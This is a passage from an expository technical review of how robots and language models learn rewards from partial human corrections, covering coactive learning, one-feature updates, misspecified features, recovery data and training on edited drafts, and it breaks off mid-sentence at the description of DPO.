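Someone who pushes the mug down to exactly the height they want can still mislead the robot about the mug's speed, tilt and distance from the people in the room. Treating the corrected trajectory as an optimal demonstration means treating the final values of these as the person's choice too, even if the person left them alone or changed them by accident.

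### Leaving something alone

Suppose the height example also includes speed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward also falls with the squared distance from the person's best speed. The robot's default speed is 0.7, and the person would like 0.4. The person pushes the mug from a height of 0.8 down to 0.2 but leaves the speed unchanged, perhaps because they are watching the height or because an arm is hard to slow by hand. Reading the corrected trajectory as a demonstration gives the right height but the wrong ideal speed, 0.7. The fraction corrected is 1 for height and 0 for speed.

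If a person makes a hundred corrections that change only the height, all of them count as evidence that the person prefers a speed of 0.7, although the robot chose that speed every time. These records also make the error hard to undo. If the person slows the arm to 0.4 on the next run, the best-fitting speed is the average of all 101 records, which is still 0.697.

The update rule that Bajcsy and colleagues use for pushes avoids this false confidence. Since the push leaves the speed unchanged, the weight for speed doesn't change either. The robot keeps moving at 0.7, but its confidence in that speed doesn't increase, so a later correction of the speed has its full effect.

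### When silence is evidence

Leaving something alone does sometimes show approval. Suppose the speed is equally likely to suit the person or to be too fast for them. If it suits them, they leave it alone. If it is too fast, they correct it with probability q, the chance that they notice the speed, mind it enough to act and have an easy way to change it. After one run without a correction, the probability that the speed suits them is

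$$P(\text{suits} \mid \text{no correction}) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-q)}$$

If the person does nothing, this probability rises from 50 to 91 per cent when they are attentive (q = 0.9), but only to 53 per cent when they are distracted (q = 0.1).

If the distracted person had an independent 10 per cent chance of correcting the speed on each run, a hundred runs without a speed correction would still make it almost certain that they approved of the speed. But people tend to overlook the same things each time. If there is a 30 per cent chance that this person never notices speed, no number of runs without a speed correction can raise the probability of approval above 77 per cent, because someone who never notices speed would never correct it.

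People supervising a shape-placing robot for Wang and colleagues let some of its mistakes pass, and a larger share of them when the robot performed poorly. They did so even though they only had to check whether each shape was going into the hole of its own colour, and had been promised a bonus for successful attempts. Wang and colleagues consider a missed correction more harmful than an unnecessary one. A missed correction can make a failure look like correct behaviour, whereas an unnecessary one still shows the robot the right target.

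They also advise researchers to put less trust in a lack of correction when the robot is highly competent, because failures made up 7 per cent of the better robot's uncorrected attempts and 4 per cent of the worse robot's. That difference was no longer significant later in the experiment, and the two percentages are hard to reconcile with the other rates they report. Without help, the worse robot would have failed 48 of its 64 attempts. People missed 11 per cent of those failures on average, so about 5 failures and nearly 16 successes should have gone uncorrected, which means about a quarter of the uncorrected attempts should have been failures. People missed 3 per cent of the better robot's mistakes, and the same calculation gives about 1 per cent. These rates suggest that a lack of correction is much less trustworthy when the robot is poor, because a poor robot makes more mistakes for people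 to miss.

The experiment measured whether people intervened at all. When someone corrects one feature and leaves another alone, we at least know they were watching. But their hands and attention were busy with the first feature, so leaving the second alone may be weaker evidence that they found it acceptable.

### Changing something by accident

When someone pushes a robot arm with seven joints, it usually moves in more than one way. Losey and colleagues give the example of a person who pushes an arm closer to the table and accidentally tilts the cup it is holding. If the robot treats the corrected trajectory as an optimal demonstration, it will learn to tilt the next cup too. Accidental tilts in random directions would cancel out over many corrections, but a person who always stands on the same side of the arm may twist it the same way each time.

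One remedy is to let the robot learn about only one feature from each correction. Bajcsy, Dragan and two co-workers proposed this in 2018. CHAI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, carries their abstract, which reports that people taught robots better this way, especially when several features needed changing. Losey and colleagues incorporate this work and explain the method in detail. Ideally, the robot would work out how its best trajectory would change if each weight changed, and then pick the weight whose effect best matched the correction. Since this takes too long during a push, they assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then picks the feature that changed most,

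$$i^* = \arg\max_i \big|\Phi_i(\xi_H) - \Phi_i(\xi_R)\big|$$

and updates only that feature's weight, with all features scaled to be comparable. If a push lowers the mug by 0.6 and tilts it by 0.1, the robot learns about height and ignores the tilt. If a gentler push lowers the mug by 0.1 and tilts it by 0.2, the robot learns only the accident.

Losey and colleagues first tested the rule on a simulated person who wanted a cup carried closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot updated all its weights at once, and 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. The two rules performed identically when the simulated person made no errors.

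Twelve people then taught a real seven-jointed arm with both rules. The arm's reward had three features: path length, distance from the table and cup angle. In one task the arm only carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants saw the desired trajectory beforehand and knew how each rule worked. The results table shows which rule brought the robot closer to the true objective by the end.

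| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overall match to the true weights | No significant difference | One at a time |
| Cup angle | One at a time | One at a time |
| Distance from the table | All at once | One at a time |

In this study, the one-feature rule did better than updating all the weights at once even when people wanted to change two things, although each update discards one of them. This is probably because the robot updates its weights at every moment of a push, so people could fix the height and then the angle. Updating all the weights at once led to more changes in the wrong direction, and participants said they had to undo more of them.

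The one-feature rule did worse in the simpler task, where it left the robot further from the right distance to the table, possibly because it discarded the person's intended change in height whenever the accidental tilt was the larger change. The rule made no significant difference to how long or how hard people pushed. Participants knew which rule was in use, so some of the benefit may have come from their adapting to it.

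A person who makes only one correction has no later chance to fix a second feature. If they lower the mug by 0.6 and deliberately slow it by 0.3 in the same movement, the one-feature rule discards the change in speed. The same problem arises when a writer shortens a draft and softens its tone before returning a single finished text.

### Corrections about a feature the robot lacks

Sometimes the person changes what they meant to change, but the robot's reward has no feature for it. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe a person who pushes a robot arm away from their body because it is too close. The reward has a feature for the arm's distance from the table but none for its distance from people. The push also happens to bring the arm nearer the table, so the robot learns to stay close to the table.

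More data doesn't fix this, because every candidate reward lacks the feature. Even a robot that keeps a full probability distribution over rewards only finds which one fits best, without checking whether any fits well. Bobu and colleagues add that check by looking at how efficient the push was. If the person had wanted the arm nearer the table, they could have pushed straight down. Pushing mostly sideways would be an inefficient way to get the same change in height.

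To measure this waste, the robot computes the gentlest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u. The estimate of how rational the person was, given what the robot knows, is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,\big(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)}$$

where k is the number of dimensions of a push, or 7 for an arm with seven joints. Suppose a push has a squared size of 10. If the gentlest equivalent has a squared size of 9, the estimate is 3.5. If it has a squared size of 1, the estimate is 0.39, and the person was probably correcting something else.

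The robot then converts the estimate into a probability that the correction concerned a known feature, using sample pushes for which the researchers knew the answer. The higher this probability, the more of the usual weight update the robot applies. If the probability is zero, it does not change its weights.

Bobu and colleagues tested the estimate on recorded pushes from 12 people. Each push was meant to change a cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle. They ran the inference with different features deleted from the robot's reward, so that the same push could concern a known feature in one run and a missing one in another. The estimates were significantly higher for pushes about known features and close to zero for pushes about missing ones. But pushes about missing features still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that updated its reward after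 every push would have learned something false.

In a live study, 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. Compared with learning from every push, checking for relevance significantly reduced regret when the robot lacked the relevant feature, but made no detectable difference when the robot had it. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the check, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted. This is understandable, since the check stops the robot from drawing a false conclusion but doesn't help it learn what the person wanted.

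*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to demonstrations. The robot estimates the rationality parameter β together with the reward weights. If β is low whatever the weights are, the robot's features probably leave something out. Bobu and colleagues warn that the robot may still find a passable explanation for a correction about a missing feature and attribute the rest to noise. This becomes more likely as the robot's set of possible rewards grows. The robot would then need many varied corrections to find that no single reward explains them all, since some reward might explain each one separately.

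The check also can't detect errors from stopping a correction early. A person who lowers the mug from 0.8 to 0.5 by pushing straight down uses the gentlest push for that change, so the estimate of β is high and the robot learns with great confidence from a half-finished correction.

### Asking about neglected features

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) propose that a robot should name the features it is unsure about and ask for more demonstrations that take them into account. In their example, a person demonstrating how to carry a coffee cup concentrates on keeping it upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy keeping the cup upright to control the distance.

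They express the ambiguity by giving each feature its own rationality parameter:

$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\Phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

A person who is indifferent to a feature has a weight θ_i near zero, while a person who isn't attending to it has a β_i near zero. Only the product of the two affects behaviour, so indifference and inattention look the same in the data. To find neglected features, the robot measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which the feature did or didn't matter. A language model supplies a prior about which features people are likely to care about. The robot then tells the person what it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. It counts these as stronger evidence about the features it asked about. In simulation, the robot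 recovered the reward better with these targeted requests than with random ones. People teaching a real arm also gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after no guidance or after watching the robot.

The method could help with the untouched speed in the mug example, but probably not in its present form. A neglected feature varies across demonstrations because nobody is controlling it, but in corrections it stays wherever the robot set it. A hundred records with a speed of exactly 0.7 would wrongly suggest that the person cared a great deal about speed. A robot learning from corrections would first have to check which values it had set itself.

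The robot also needs to have the feature already, since it can ask only about features on its list. For the person who pushes the arm away from their body, the robot would first need a feature for the distance between the arm and the body. Researchers have also had robots respond to an unexplained correction by asking the person for a few example movements that teach the missing feature.

### Recordings of a mistake and its recovery

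When a person takes over in the middle of a task, the recording usually contains the robot's mistake, the person's recovery from it and some ordinary progress. Treating the whole recording as optimal means assuming the person wanted all three. Suppose the robot carries the mug at a height of 0.8 for four seconds, then the person spends two seconds lowering it evenly to 0.2 and keeps it there for another four seconds. The average height over the recording is 0.5. If the robot treats each moment as a choice of height, the ideal height that best fits the recording is also 0.5, even though the person wanted 0.2 and reached it.

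The recovery can also mislead the robot. If the robot carries the mug past the table, the person has to bring it back. The learned reward may have to favour long paths to make this detour optimal among all possible trajectories, including those that never go past the table. The robot then values the return movement itself, although it was only needed to repair the mistake.

Starting the demonstration at the takeover, and comparing it only with trajectories that begin there, avoids much of this. If a mug is already past the table, a person with the true reward would move it back. Wang and Fitzgerald likewise separate the behaviour before the intervention from the behaviour after it. *OopsieRecover* (2026) treats a window of steps just before the takeover as evidence of failure, and the steps under human control as a preferred way to continue. The timing of an intervention can be evidence too,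 as in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026).

The clearest evidence about mixed recordings comes from robots trained by imitation, without an inferred reward. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, collected two kinds of corrections for an arm that picked up a banana, folded a towel, and put a carrot in a pot and a lemon in a drawer. For the first kind, the operator watched the robot and stepped in when something went wrong or looked likely to. For the second, a headset showed the robot's planned path in the room, so the operator could step in before the mistake and had less to recover from.

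Robots trained on the late corrections often made recovery movements when nothing was wrong. Jiang and colleagues counted these movements in ten successful attempts for each combination of task, training method and amount of data. Robots trained on early corrections made about a tenth as many. The reduction appeared in every task and with both training methods.

But *RaC* (2025) finds that training on recoveries makes robots better at retrying after a failure, which improves performance and data efficiency. In its method, operators return the robot to a familiar situation and then complete that part of the task, so every recovery is followed by an example of progress. The paper recommends ending the attempt there, because later stages would start from situations that the robot and the person had produced together.

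Jiang and colleagues' success rates fit this more favourable view. When they trained the robot to imitate the corrections, early corrections worked better than late ones on two tasks, worse on one and equally well on the fourth. A mixture of both worked best on all four, with success rates of 36 to 60 per cent. Each rate comes from 25 attempts, so some differences are only one or two attempts. The same mixture achieved only 0 to 20 per cent when they instead trained the robot to prefer each correction to the action it had planned.

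Recordings of recoveries can improve a policy, even if they sometimes cause it to back up needlessly, because it can learn to back up only when the mug is past the table. A reward with a positive weight on path length, however, favours detours everywhere, including on tables where the robot has never made a mistake.

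## Repeated corrections and when the error disappears

If a person wants a mug carried at a height of 0.2, but a hundred corrections each move it only from 0.8 to 0.5, a robot that treats those corrections as optimal will learn the wrong height. The corrections will differ if the robot changes its behaviour after each one. After the first, it carries the mug at 0.5, and the person again pushes it half the remaining distance, to 0.35. The next correction brings it to 0.275. Each correction still misses the height the person wants, but the error halves each time, and after ten rounds it has fallen from 0.6 to less than 0.001.

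The robot can make good choices in new situations well before then. In the earlier example with shelf gaps at 0.1 and 0.7, it picks the right gap once its ideal height drops below 0.4, which happens in the second round. Smaller corrections take longer. If each correction covers only a tenth of the remaining distance, about a third of the original error is left after ten rounds.

### The feature-difference update

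The robot doesn't have to adopt the corrected height to improve in this way. The rule that Bajcsy and colleagues use for pushes only moves the weights in the direction of the correction. Written out in full, their model of a noisily rational person who minds effort is

$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_H) - \lambda\|\xi_H-\xi_R\|^2\big)}{\int \exp\big(\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi) - \lambda\|\xi-\xi_R\|^2\big)\,d\xi}$$

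Bajcsy and colleagues approximate the integral with Laplace's method, which replaces it with a formula based on the function's value and curvature near its peak. The effort is zero at ξ_R, the trajectory they expand around, so the integral reduces to exp(θ·Φ(ξ_R)), apart from a factor that they ignore. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) \approx \theta\cdot\big(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big) - \lambda\|\xi_H-\xi_R\|^2$$

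The effort term doesn't depend on θ and drops out. The remaining term is linear in θ and therefore has no peak. Weights that lie further in the direction of the correction always fit better, and only a prior stops them from growing without limit. Bajcsy and colleagues use a bell-shaped prior centred on the robot's initial weights θ̂₀, so that the best estimate maximizes

$$\sum_t \theta\cdot\big(\Phi(\xi_H^t)-\Phi(\xi_R^t)\big) - \frac{1}{2a}\|\theta-\hat\theta_0\|^2$$

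where the superscript t numbers the corrections and a says how loosely the prior holds the weights. Setting the slope to zero gives the update

$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t + a\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H^t) - \Phi(\xi_R^t)\big)$$

This is the rule from the discussion of effort, with the step size now written a because α will soon mean something else.

The approximate likelihood shows which way to move the weight but not how far. The exact likelihood would also show how far, if the robot had a value for how much the person minds effort.

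With repeated corrections, the direction is enough. The part of the height reward that θ multiplies is 1 − 2h, so a correction from h_R to h_C changes this feature by 2(h_R − h_C). Since the robot always carries the mug at 1 − θ, the update becomes

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + 2a\eta\,(\theta^* - \theta)$$

Each round multiplies the error by 1 − 2aη, so the error shrinks to zero if η is positive and aη is less than 1. A step size of 0.5 gives the same heights as treating each new correction as optimal. A step size of 0.1 also brings the error to zero, but it removes only a tenth of the error per round when the person corrects half the distance. With a step size of 1 and a person who corrects the whole distance, the robot overshoots the true weight every round and never settles.

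Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule with ten people and a seven-jointed arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. They compared the learning robot with one that yielded to pushes and then returned to its old path. People pushed the learning robot with significantly less force and for less time, and its motion was closer to the desired one. They agreed more strongly that it understood them, but didn't find it more predictable. The experiment shows that learning from pushes works better than ignoring them, but it didn't include a robot that fitted its reward fully to each correction.

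### A direction or a destination

Treating the correction as a demonstration can produce the same update. When a reward is fitted to a demonstration, the gradient of the log-likelihood is the demonstration's features minus the average features under the current model. If the model is confident, that average is close to the features of the robot's own trajectory, so the first step of the fit goes in the same direction as the feature-difference update.

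Bajcsy and colleagues make a similar observation about maximum margin planning, a margin method that treats a demonstration as clearly best. If ξ_H is a new demonstration, their rule is an online version of that method. If ξ_H is the robot's trajectory with one point improved, the same rule matches coactive learning, which assumes much less about the person, so readers can't tell from the formula alone which assumption a designer has made.

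The assumptions matter once the program takes a second step on the same correction. A demonstration fit uses the correction as its target, recomputing the model's average and updating until the two match, so after a push to 0.5 it stops at 0.5. A single step moves in the direction of the correction, and the step size determines where the robot ends up.

Treating each correction as optimal does no lasting harm in the height example if the robot fits only the newest correction, which is how it got from 0.8 to 0.275. The robot improves more slowly if, after every round, it fits all the corrections so far, each as an optimal demonstration. Its ideal height is then their average, and it goes from 0.8 to 0.5, 0.425 and 0.388. After ten rounds it is still at 0.306, while the robot that uses only the newest correction is within a thousandth of 0.2. The early corrections improved on behaviour the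 robot has since abandoned, and they now keep the average too high.

### Coactive learning

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, proved that partial corrections can train a system even if the task changes every round. Their examples include a search engine whose user clicks on results further down the list, and a translation program whose user fixes part of the text. The user's version is usually better than the system's but probably not the best possible. In their account, the user picks roughly the best of the options they consider, and the system doesn't need to know which options those were.

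In round t, the system produces the trajectory ξ_R^t, the person returns ξ_C^t, and the best trajectory for the task would have been ξ_*^t. The aim is a low average regret over T rounds:

$$\text{REG}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r(\xi_*^t) - r(\xi_R^t)\big)$$

Shivaswamy and Joachims measure the quality of a correction by the share of the available improvement that it achieves. Corrections are α-informative if

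$$r(\xi_C^t) - r(\xi_R^t) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(r(\xi_*^t) - r(\xi_R^t)\big) - s_t$$

where α is between 0 and 1 and the slack s_t makes up the difference in rounds where the person falls short of that share. An optimal correction has α = 1 and no slack.

The fraction corrected, η, is a share of the distance, while α is a share of the reward. In the height example, a correction reduces the distance to the ideal by a factor of 1 − η and the regret by the square of that, so

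$$\alpha = 1-(1-\eta)^2$$

Correcting half the distance therefore achieves 75 per cent of the possible improvement, and correcting a tenth achieves 19 per cent. Overcorrecting by a third achieves 89 per cent, because the mug still ends up much closer to where the person wants it.

The learning algorithm, the preference perceptron, also appears in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011). It starts with all weights at zero, produces the best trajectory under its current weights, and adds the feature difference Φ(ξ_C^t) − Φ(ξ_R^t) after each correction. The step size doesn't need careful tuning, because doubling every step would double all the weights without changing the system's choices.

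### Why the regret shrinks

The proof compares two quantities that grow at different speeds. Write w_t for the weights in round t, Δ_t for the feature difference and R for the largest possible size of a feature vector. After an update, the squared length of the weights is

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = \|w_t\|^2 + 2\,w_t\cdot\Delta_t + \|\Delta_t\|^2$$

The middle term is never positive, because the system chose ξ_R^t as the best trajectory under w_t, so the correction cannot score higher under the same weights. The last term is at most 4R². The squared length therefore grows by at most 4R² per round, so the length is at most 2R√T after T rounds.

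Now compare the weights with the person's true weights θ*. Each update adds θ*·Δ_t to their product, and this is exactly the true improvement that the person made in that round. Hence

$$\theta^*\cdot w_{T+1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r(\xi_C^t)-r(\xi_R^t)\big)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so the total improvement is at most 2R√T‖θ*‖. If people kept making large improvements, the total would grow in proportion to T and break this limit. The average improvement must therefore shrink. Since each correction achieves at least a share α of the available improvement, apart from slack, the regret must shrink with it:

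$$\text{REG}_T \le \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t + \frac{2R\|\theta^*\|}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

The proof doesn't require any correction to be optimal. The algorithm doesn't use α, so the designer needn't know how thorough people's corrections are. Without slack, the average regret goes to zero, and less thorough corrections only weaken the guarantee by a factor of 1/α.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general, even with optimal corrections. Their counterexample has T tasks, each with two options and its own feature, so what the system learns from one task doesn't help with the next. Whatever the system picks, the true weights could favour the other option.

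With a fixed number of features, the rate can be better. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) reports that total regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds when people show optimal actions, and with the square root of their accumulated suboptimality when they don't. But it measures regret against what people actually did, so a robot could do well by matching half-finished corrections. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) cites an earlier bound on total regret that doesn't grow with the number of rounds, though it grows faster than exponentially with the number of features.

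The coactive guarantee can be loose. With two features for the height example, it bounds average regret below about 0.22 after 100 half corrections, but the robot that halves its error each round has a total regret of only 0.48, or less than 0.005 per round. The guarantee applies to regret rather than weights, so the system may behave well on the tasks it meets without having learned the person's true reward. It also assumes the reward is linear in features the system already has.

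Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015), in *Coactive Learning*, relax the requirements on people further. Corrections need to be α-informative only on average over what a person might do, so occasional corrections can make things worse. Slack can also be negative, so unusually good corrections can offset bad ones. They trace their algorithms to the old idea in optimization that a method can descend without knowing the steepest direction if each step points at least partly downhill.

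*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extends the bound to nonlinear rewards. It replaces the second term with the total loss of a learner that predicts which of two outputs is better. The system shows the output it scores highest, so whenever a correction is a real improvement, the system had ranked the two outputs in the wrong order. The regret goes to zero if the learner's total loss grows more slowly than the number of corrections, but nobody has proved that this holds for large neural networks. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) also analyzes text edits theoretically.

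### Tests with weak and noisy corrections

The theory requires people's corrections to be improvements. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this using records of 16 students answering questions with Google. They moved the results each student clicked to the top of the original ranking, and five assessors judged the relevance of the results. The new ranking was better for about 60 per cent of the searches, worse for about 10 per cent, and identical for most of the rest. Some students had unknowingly received the results in reverse order or with the top two swapped, but their clicks were still reliable.

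Shivaswamy and Joachims then varied the quality of the corrections in simulations. In one, the system recommended 1,500 films in turn to each simulated user, who answered with the worst film that still met a required value of α. Average regret fell towards zero for every value of α, but faster for higher values. In a web search simulation, corrections with α = 0.1 led to more regret than optimal ones, but much less than ten times as much, partly because the simulated users often gave better corrections than α required.

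When the simulated users instead followed real relevance ratings, which no linear reward fits perfectly, the regret levelled off above zero, as the slack term predicts. The preference perceptron still did better than a ranking method that the researchers retrained each time the data grew by 10%. It also finished in about 30 minutes, while the ranking method took 20 hours.

In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) applied coactive learning to two robots, a Baxter at a grocery checkout and a PR2 doing household tasks. People could pick a better trajectory from a ranked list or correct one point of a trajectory. They made corrections by moving the Baxter's arm by hand or by dragging a marker in a simulator for the PR2. Jeon and colleagues describe this method as treating improved trajectories as demonstrations, but Jain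 and colleagues assume only that each improved trajectory is better than the robot's.

Their experiments include the comparison missing from Bajcsy and colleagues' study. A baseline method, based on maximum margin planning, treated every correction as optimal and refitted the reward to all the corrections so far after each round. Experts had rated thousands of trajectories from 1 to 5. Each score below is the expert rating of a method's top choice divided by the best available rating, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

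| Method | Grocery checkout | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Path planner that ignores preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Preferences coded by hand | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Full refit, corrections treated as optimal | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| One step per correction | 0.89 | 0.85 |

At the checkout, the full refit was barely better than ignoring preferences. Jain and colleagues say this is because it accumulates contradictory examples, as the robot that averages all its corrections does in the height example. But the averaging robot improves steadily, so contradictory examples may not explain the whole gap. The refit also had to score each correction above the alternatives by a margin, which the averaging robot doesn't have to do. On household tasks that mostly concerned the object in the robot's hand, such as pouring, the refit scored 0.83, not far below the one-step method's 0.93.

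Seven people also trained the robots themselves, stopping when they were satisfied with the top trajectory. This took about five pieces of feedback per task, and about five and a half minutes on the Baxter. The five people who used the Baxter rated their own final trajectories 3.8 out of 5 on average, so many of them could apparently imagine something better even though they had chosen to stop.

### Corrections of an old system

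Repeated corrections remove the error only if people are correcting the system's current behavior. The error remains if a company collects thousands of corrections to one version of a system and trains the next version on that fixed log. If the log is full of pushes from 0.8 to 0.5, a robot trained on them as demonstrations ends up at 0.5. Berzak and colleagues' annotators likewise corrected each parser's output once, and the parser never changed in response.

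Using the log only for its direction doesn't solve the problem. With a step size of 0.5, each pass over the correction from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the weight by 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5, then to the true value of 0.8, and then past the top of the range. Nothing in the log shows that the robot should have stopped after two passes. A person watching the robot would have stopped pushing the mug down at that point, and would have pushed it back up after the third pass.

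The proof of the coactive bound fails at the same place, because it relies on the original trajectory being best under the current weights to limit how fast the weights can grow. In a log, the original trajectory is best under the old weights. Once the new weights favour the correction, every further pass lengthens the weight vector in the same direction.

Retraining occasionally is a middle course. Shivaswamy and Joachims consider a system that updates its weights only after every k corrections, and obtain the bound

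$$\text{REG}_T \le \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t + \frac{2R\|\theta^*\|\sqrt{k}}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

If k equals T, so that the system never changes during the corrections, the last term stops shrinking. Their 2015 paper also reports that learning from batches is substantially faster in practice than the bound suggests. In the height example, though, the remaining error depends only on the number of versions. If people correct half of each version's error and the designers adopt the corrected height at each retraining, the error falls to an eighth after three versions, whether each version receives one correction or a thousand.

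Tucker and colleagues keep their data fresh by taking one training step on each batch of corrections, typically 64, and collecting the next batch from the updated model. In simulations with film reviews, the model improved at every level of correction quality they tested (target α from 0.1 to 1). They also found that corrections became less reliable as the model improved. In noisy versions of two larger experiments, the share of "improvements" that made the text worse rose to over 35 per cent for summaries and over 45 per cent for an assistant's answers, because good text was harder for the simulated editor to improve. The model kept learning, but a real editor who runs out of useful changes could add slack just when the system is close to what they want.

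### Errors that people stop correcting

A person can also stop correcting while the system is still wrong. The table shows what happens to the mug if the robot adopts the corrected height after each round, starting from 0.8.

| Person | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects half the distance | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.2 |
| Can move the arm by 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
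| Overcorrects by a third | 0 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| Ignores errors of up to 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Of the people who undershoot at first, the one who ignores small errors makes the best first correction but is the only one who leaves a lasting error. If they would slightly prefer 0.2 but don't say so, every later round has a regret of 0.01. Without a correction there is no improvement, so the slack in each of those rounds is 0.01α. The bound divides the slack by α, so its slack term settles at 0.01, which equals the remaining regret.

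An overlooked feature has the same effect. If the person never slows the mug from 0.7 to their preferred 0.4, a regret of 0.09 remains even after the height is perfect.

Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, simulated teachers who ignore small errors. A small robotic car had to follow a path through a house while keeping away from stairs and chairs. The teacher corrected the car only when its choice was worse than the ideal by more than a threshold, and the researchers tried five thresholds from 0 to 1. Higher thresholds led to fewer corrections and a larger remaining loss. At the highest thresholds, the car followed the path regardless of the stairs and chairs.

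In the same study, one kind of feedback was the teacher's best action out of 64. With a threshold of 1, the loss still levelled off well above zero in two of the three test houses, while the number of corrections stopped growing. Even optimal corrections therefore don't guarantee an accurate reward if the system learns in small steps and people stop correcting it once it is good enough. Schmittle and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 0.25 to 0.5 to balance accuracy against the teacher's effort.

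Wang and colleagues' participants gave the more capable robot less leeway, so real people may become less tolerant as a single robot improves. If they do, the final error will be smaller than their initial tolerance suggests.

Anchoring is harder to predict. Someone who stopped at 0.5 to save effort will still find it too high tomorrow, but a person who sincerely judged 0.5 to be right has no reason to push again, so the robot stays there. A new person with the same tastes might move it on to 0.35, because their judgement would be anchored to the new starting point of 0.5. Corrections from many people, or from the same person after a long break, could remove an error that one person's consecutive corrections would leave in place.

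### Corrections that make sense only together

Coactive learning tolerates a few harmful corrections but needs people to improve the behaviour on average. Sometimes a person has to make the behaviour worse before they can improve it. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) give the example of two robot arms that carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time, so the first push towards the correct side squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the other arm restores its shape. A robot that learns from the first push alone will infer that the person doesn't mind squeezing the bag.

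Waiting for the final trajectory avoids this mistake, but treating that trajectory as optimal can still miss what the person was trying to achieve. Because the person corrects one arm at a time, the bag may have the right shape in some parts of the trajectory and the right position in others, but not both throughout.

Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of K corrections. If ξ_i is the trajectory after the i-th push and u_i is the push itself, the score is

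$$D(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\delta^{K-i}\,r_\theta(\xi_i) - \gamma\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|u_i\|^2$$

The probability of a sequence rises exponentially with its score. The factor δ gives earlier trajectories less weight than later ones, and γ sets how heavily effort is penalized. A better result can therefore outweigh a temporary loss, but the model still assigns a low probability to people crushing the groceries along the way.

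To tell whether a sequence of corrections fits a particular reward, the robot compares the sequence's score with the best score that any K corrections could have achieved under that reward. To find that best score, the program samples the correction times at random, then optimizes the pushes. It does this in advance for each candidate reward, so the robot can update its beliefs while the person is still correcting it.

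Nine people corrected the two arms in five trials each, and the robot had to identify which of three candidate rewards they had been told to teach. It was right 82 per cent of the time when it considered the whole sequence of corrections, 53 per cent when it used only the final trajectory, and 31 per cent when it treated each push separately, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. In a browser-based simulation with 15 people, the final trajectory was about as informative as the sequence with one robot but much less informative with two.

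The sample was small, and accuracy varied a lot between participants. With only three candidates, the robot didn't have to estimate how strongly people held each preference. The model still assumes that people choose a nearly optimal sequence, given the effort involved. If someone pushes the first arm and then gets distracted, the bag stays squeezed, and the robot never gets the second push that would have shown the person didn't want that.

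## Language models trained on edited drafts

Suppose a language model drafts an email that is too long and too formal. The user shortens it but leaves the formal tone, then sends it. The company that runs the model now has a record of the prompt x, the draft y and the edited draft y′. If the next model learns from the edited draft as though it were the best possible email, it will learn to be brief and formal.

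### Three ways to train on one edit

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, by Misra, Pacchiano and two co-workers, compares three ways of learning from such a record. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model to make the edited drafts as probable as possible:

$$\max_\pi\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i)$$

Here n is the number of records and π is the model's policy, which gives the probability of each text in response to a prompt. The formula does not include the original draft. It applies the demonstration reading to text, and a draft that the user left unedited counts as much as one they rewrote.

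Preference training uses the record only as evidence that y′ is better than y. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. It raises the probability of the edited draft relative to the original, measured against the old model π_ref. For each record, it tries to make the following as large as possible:

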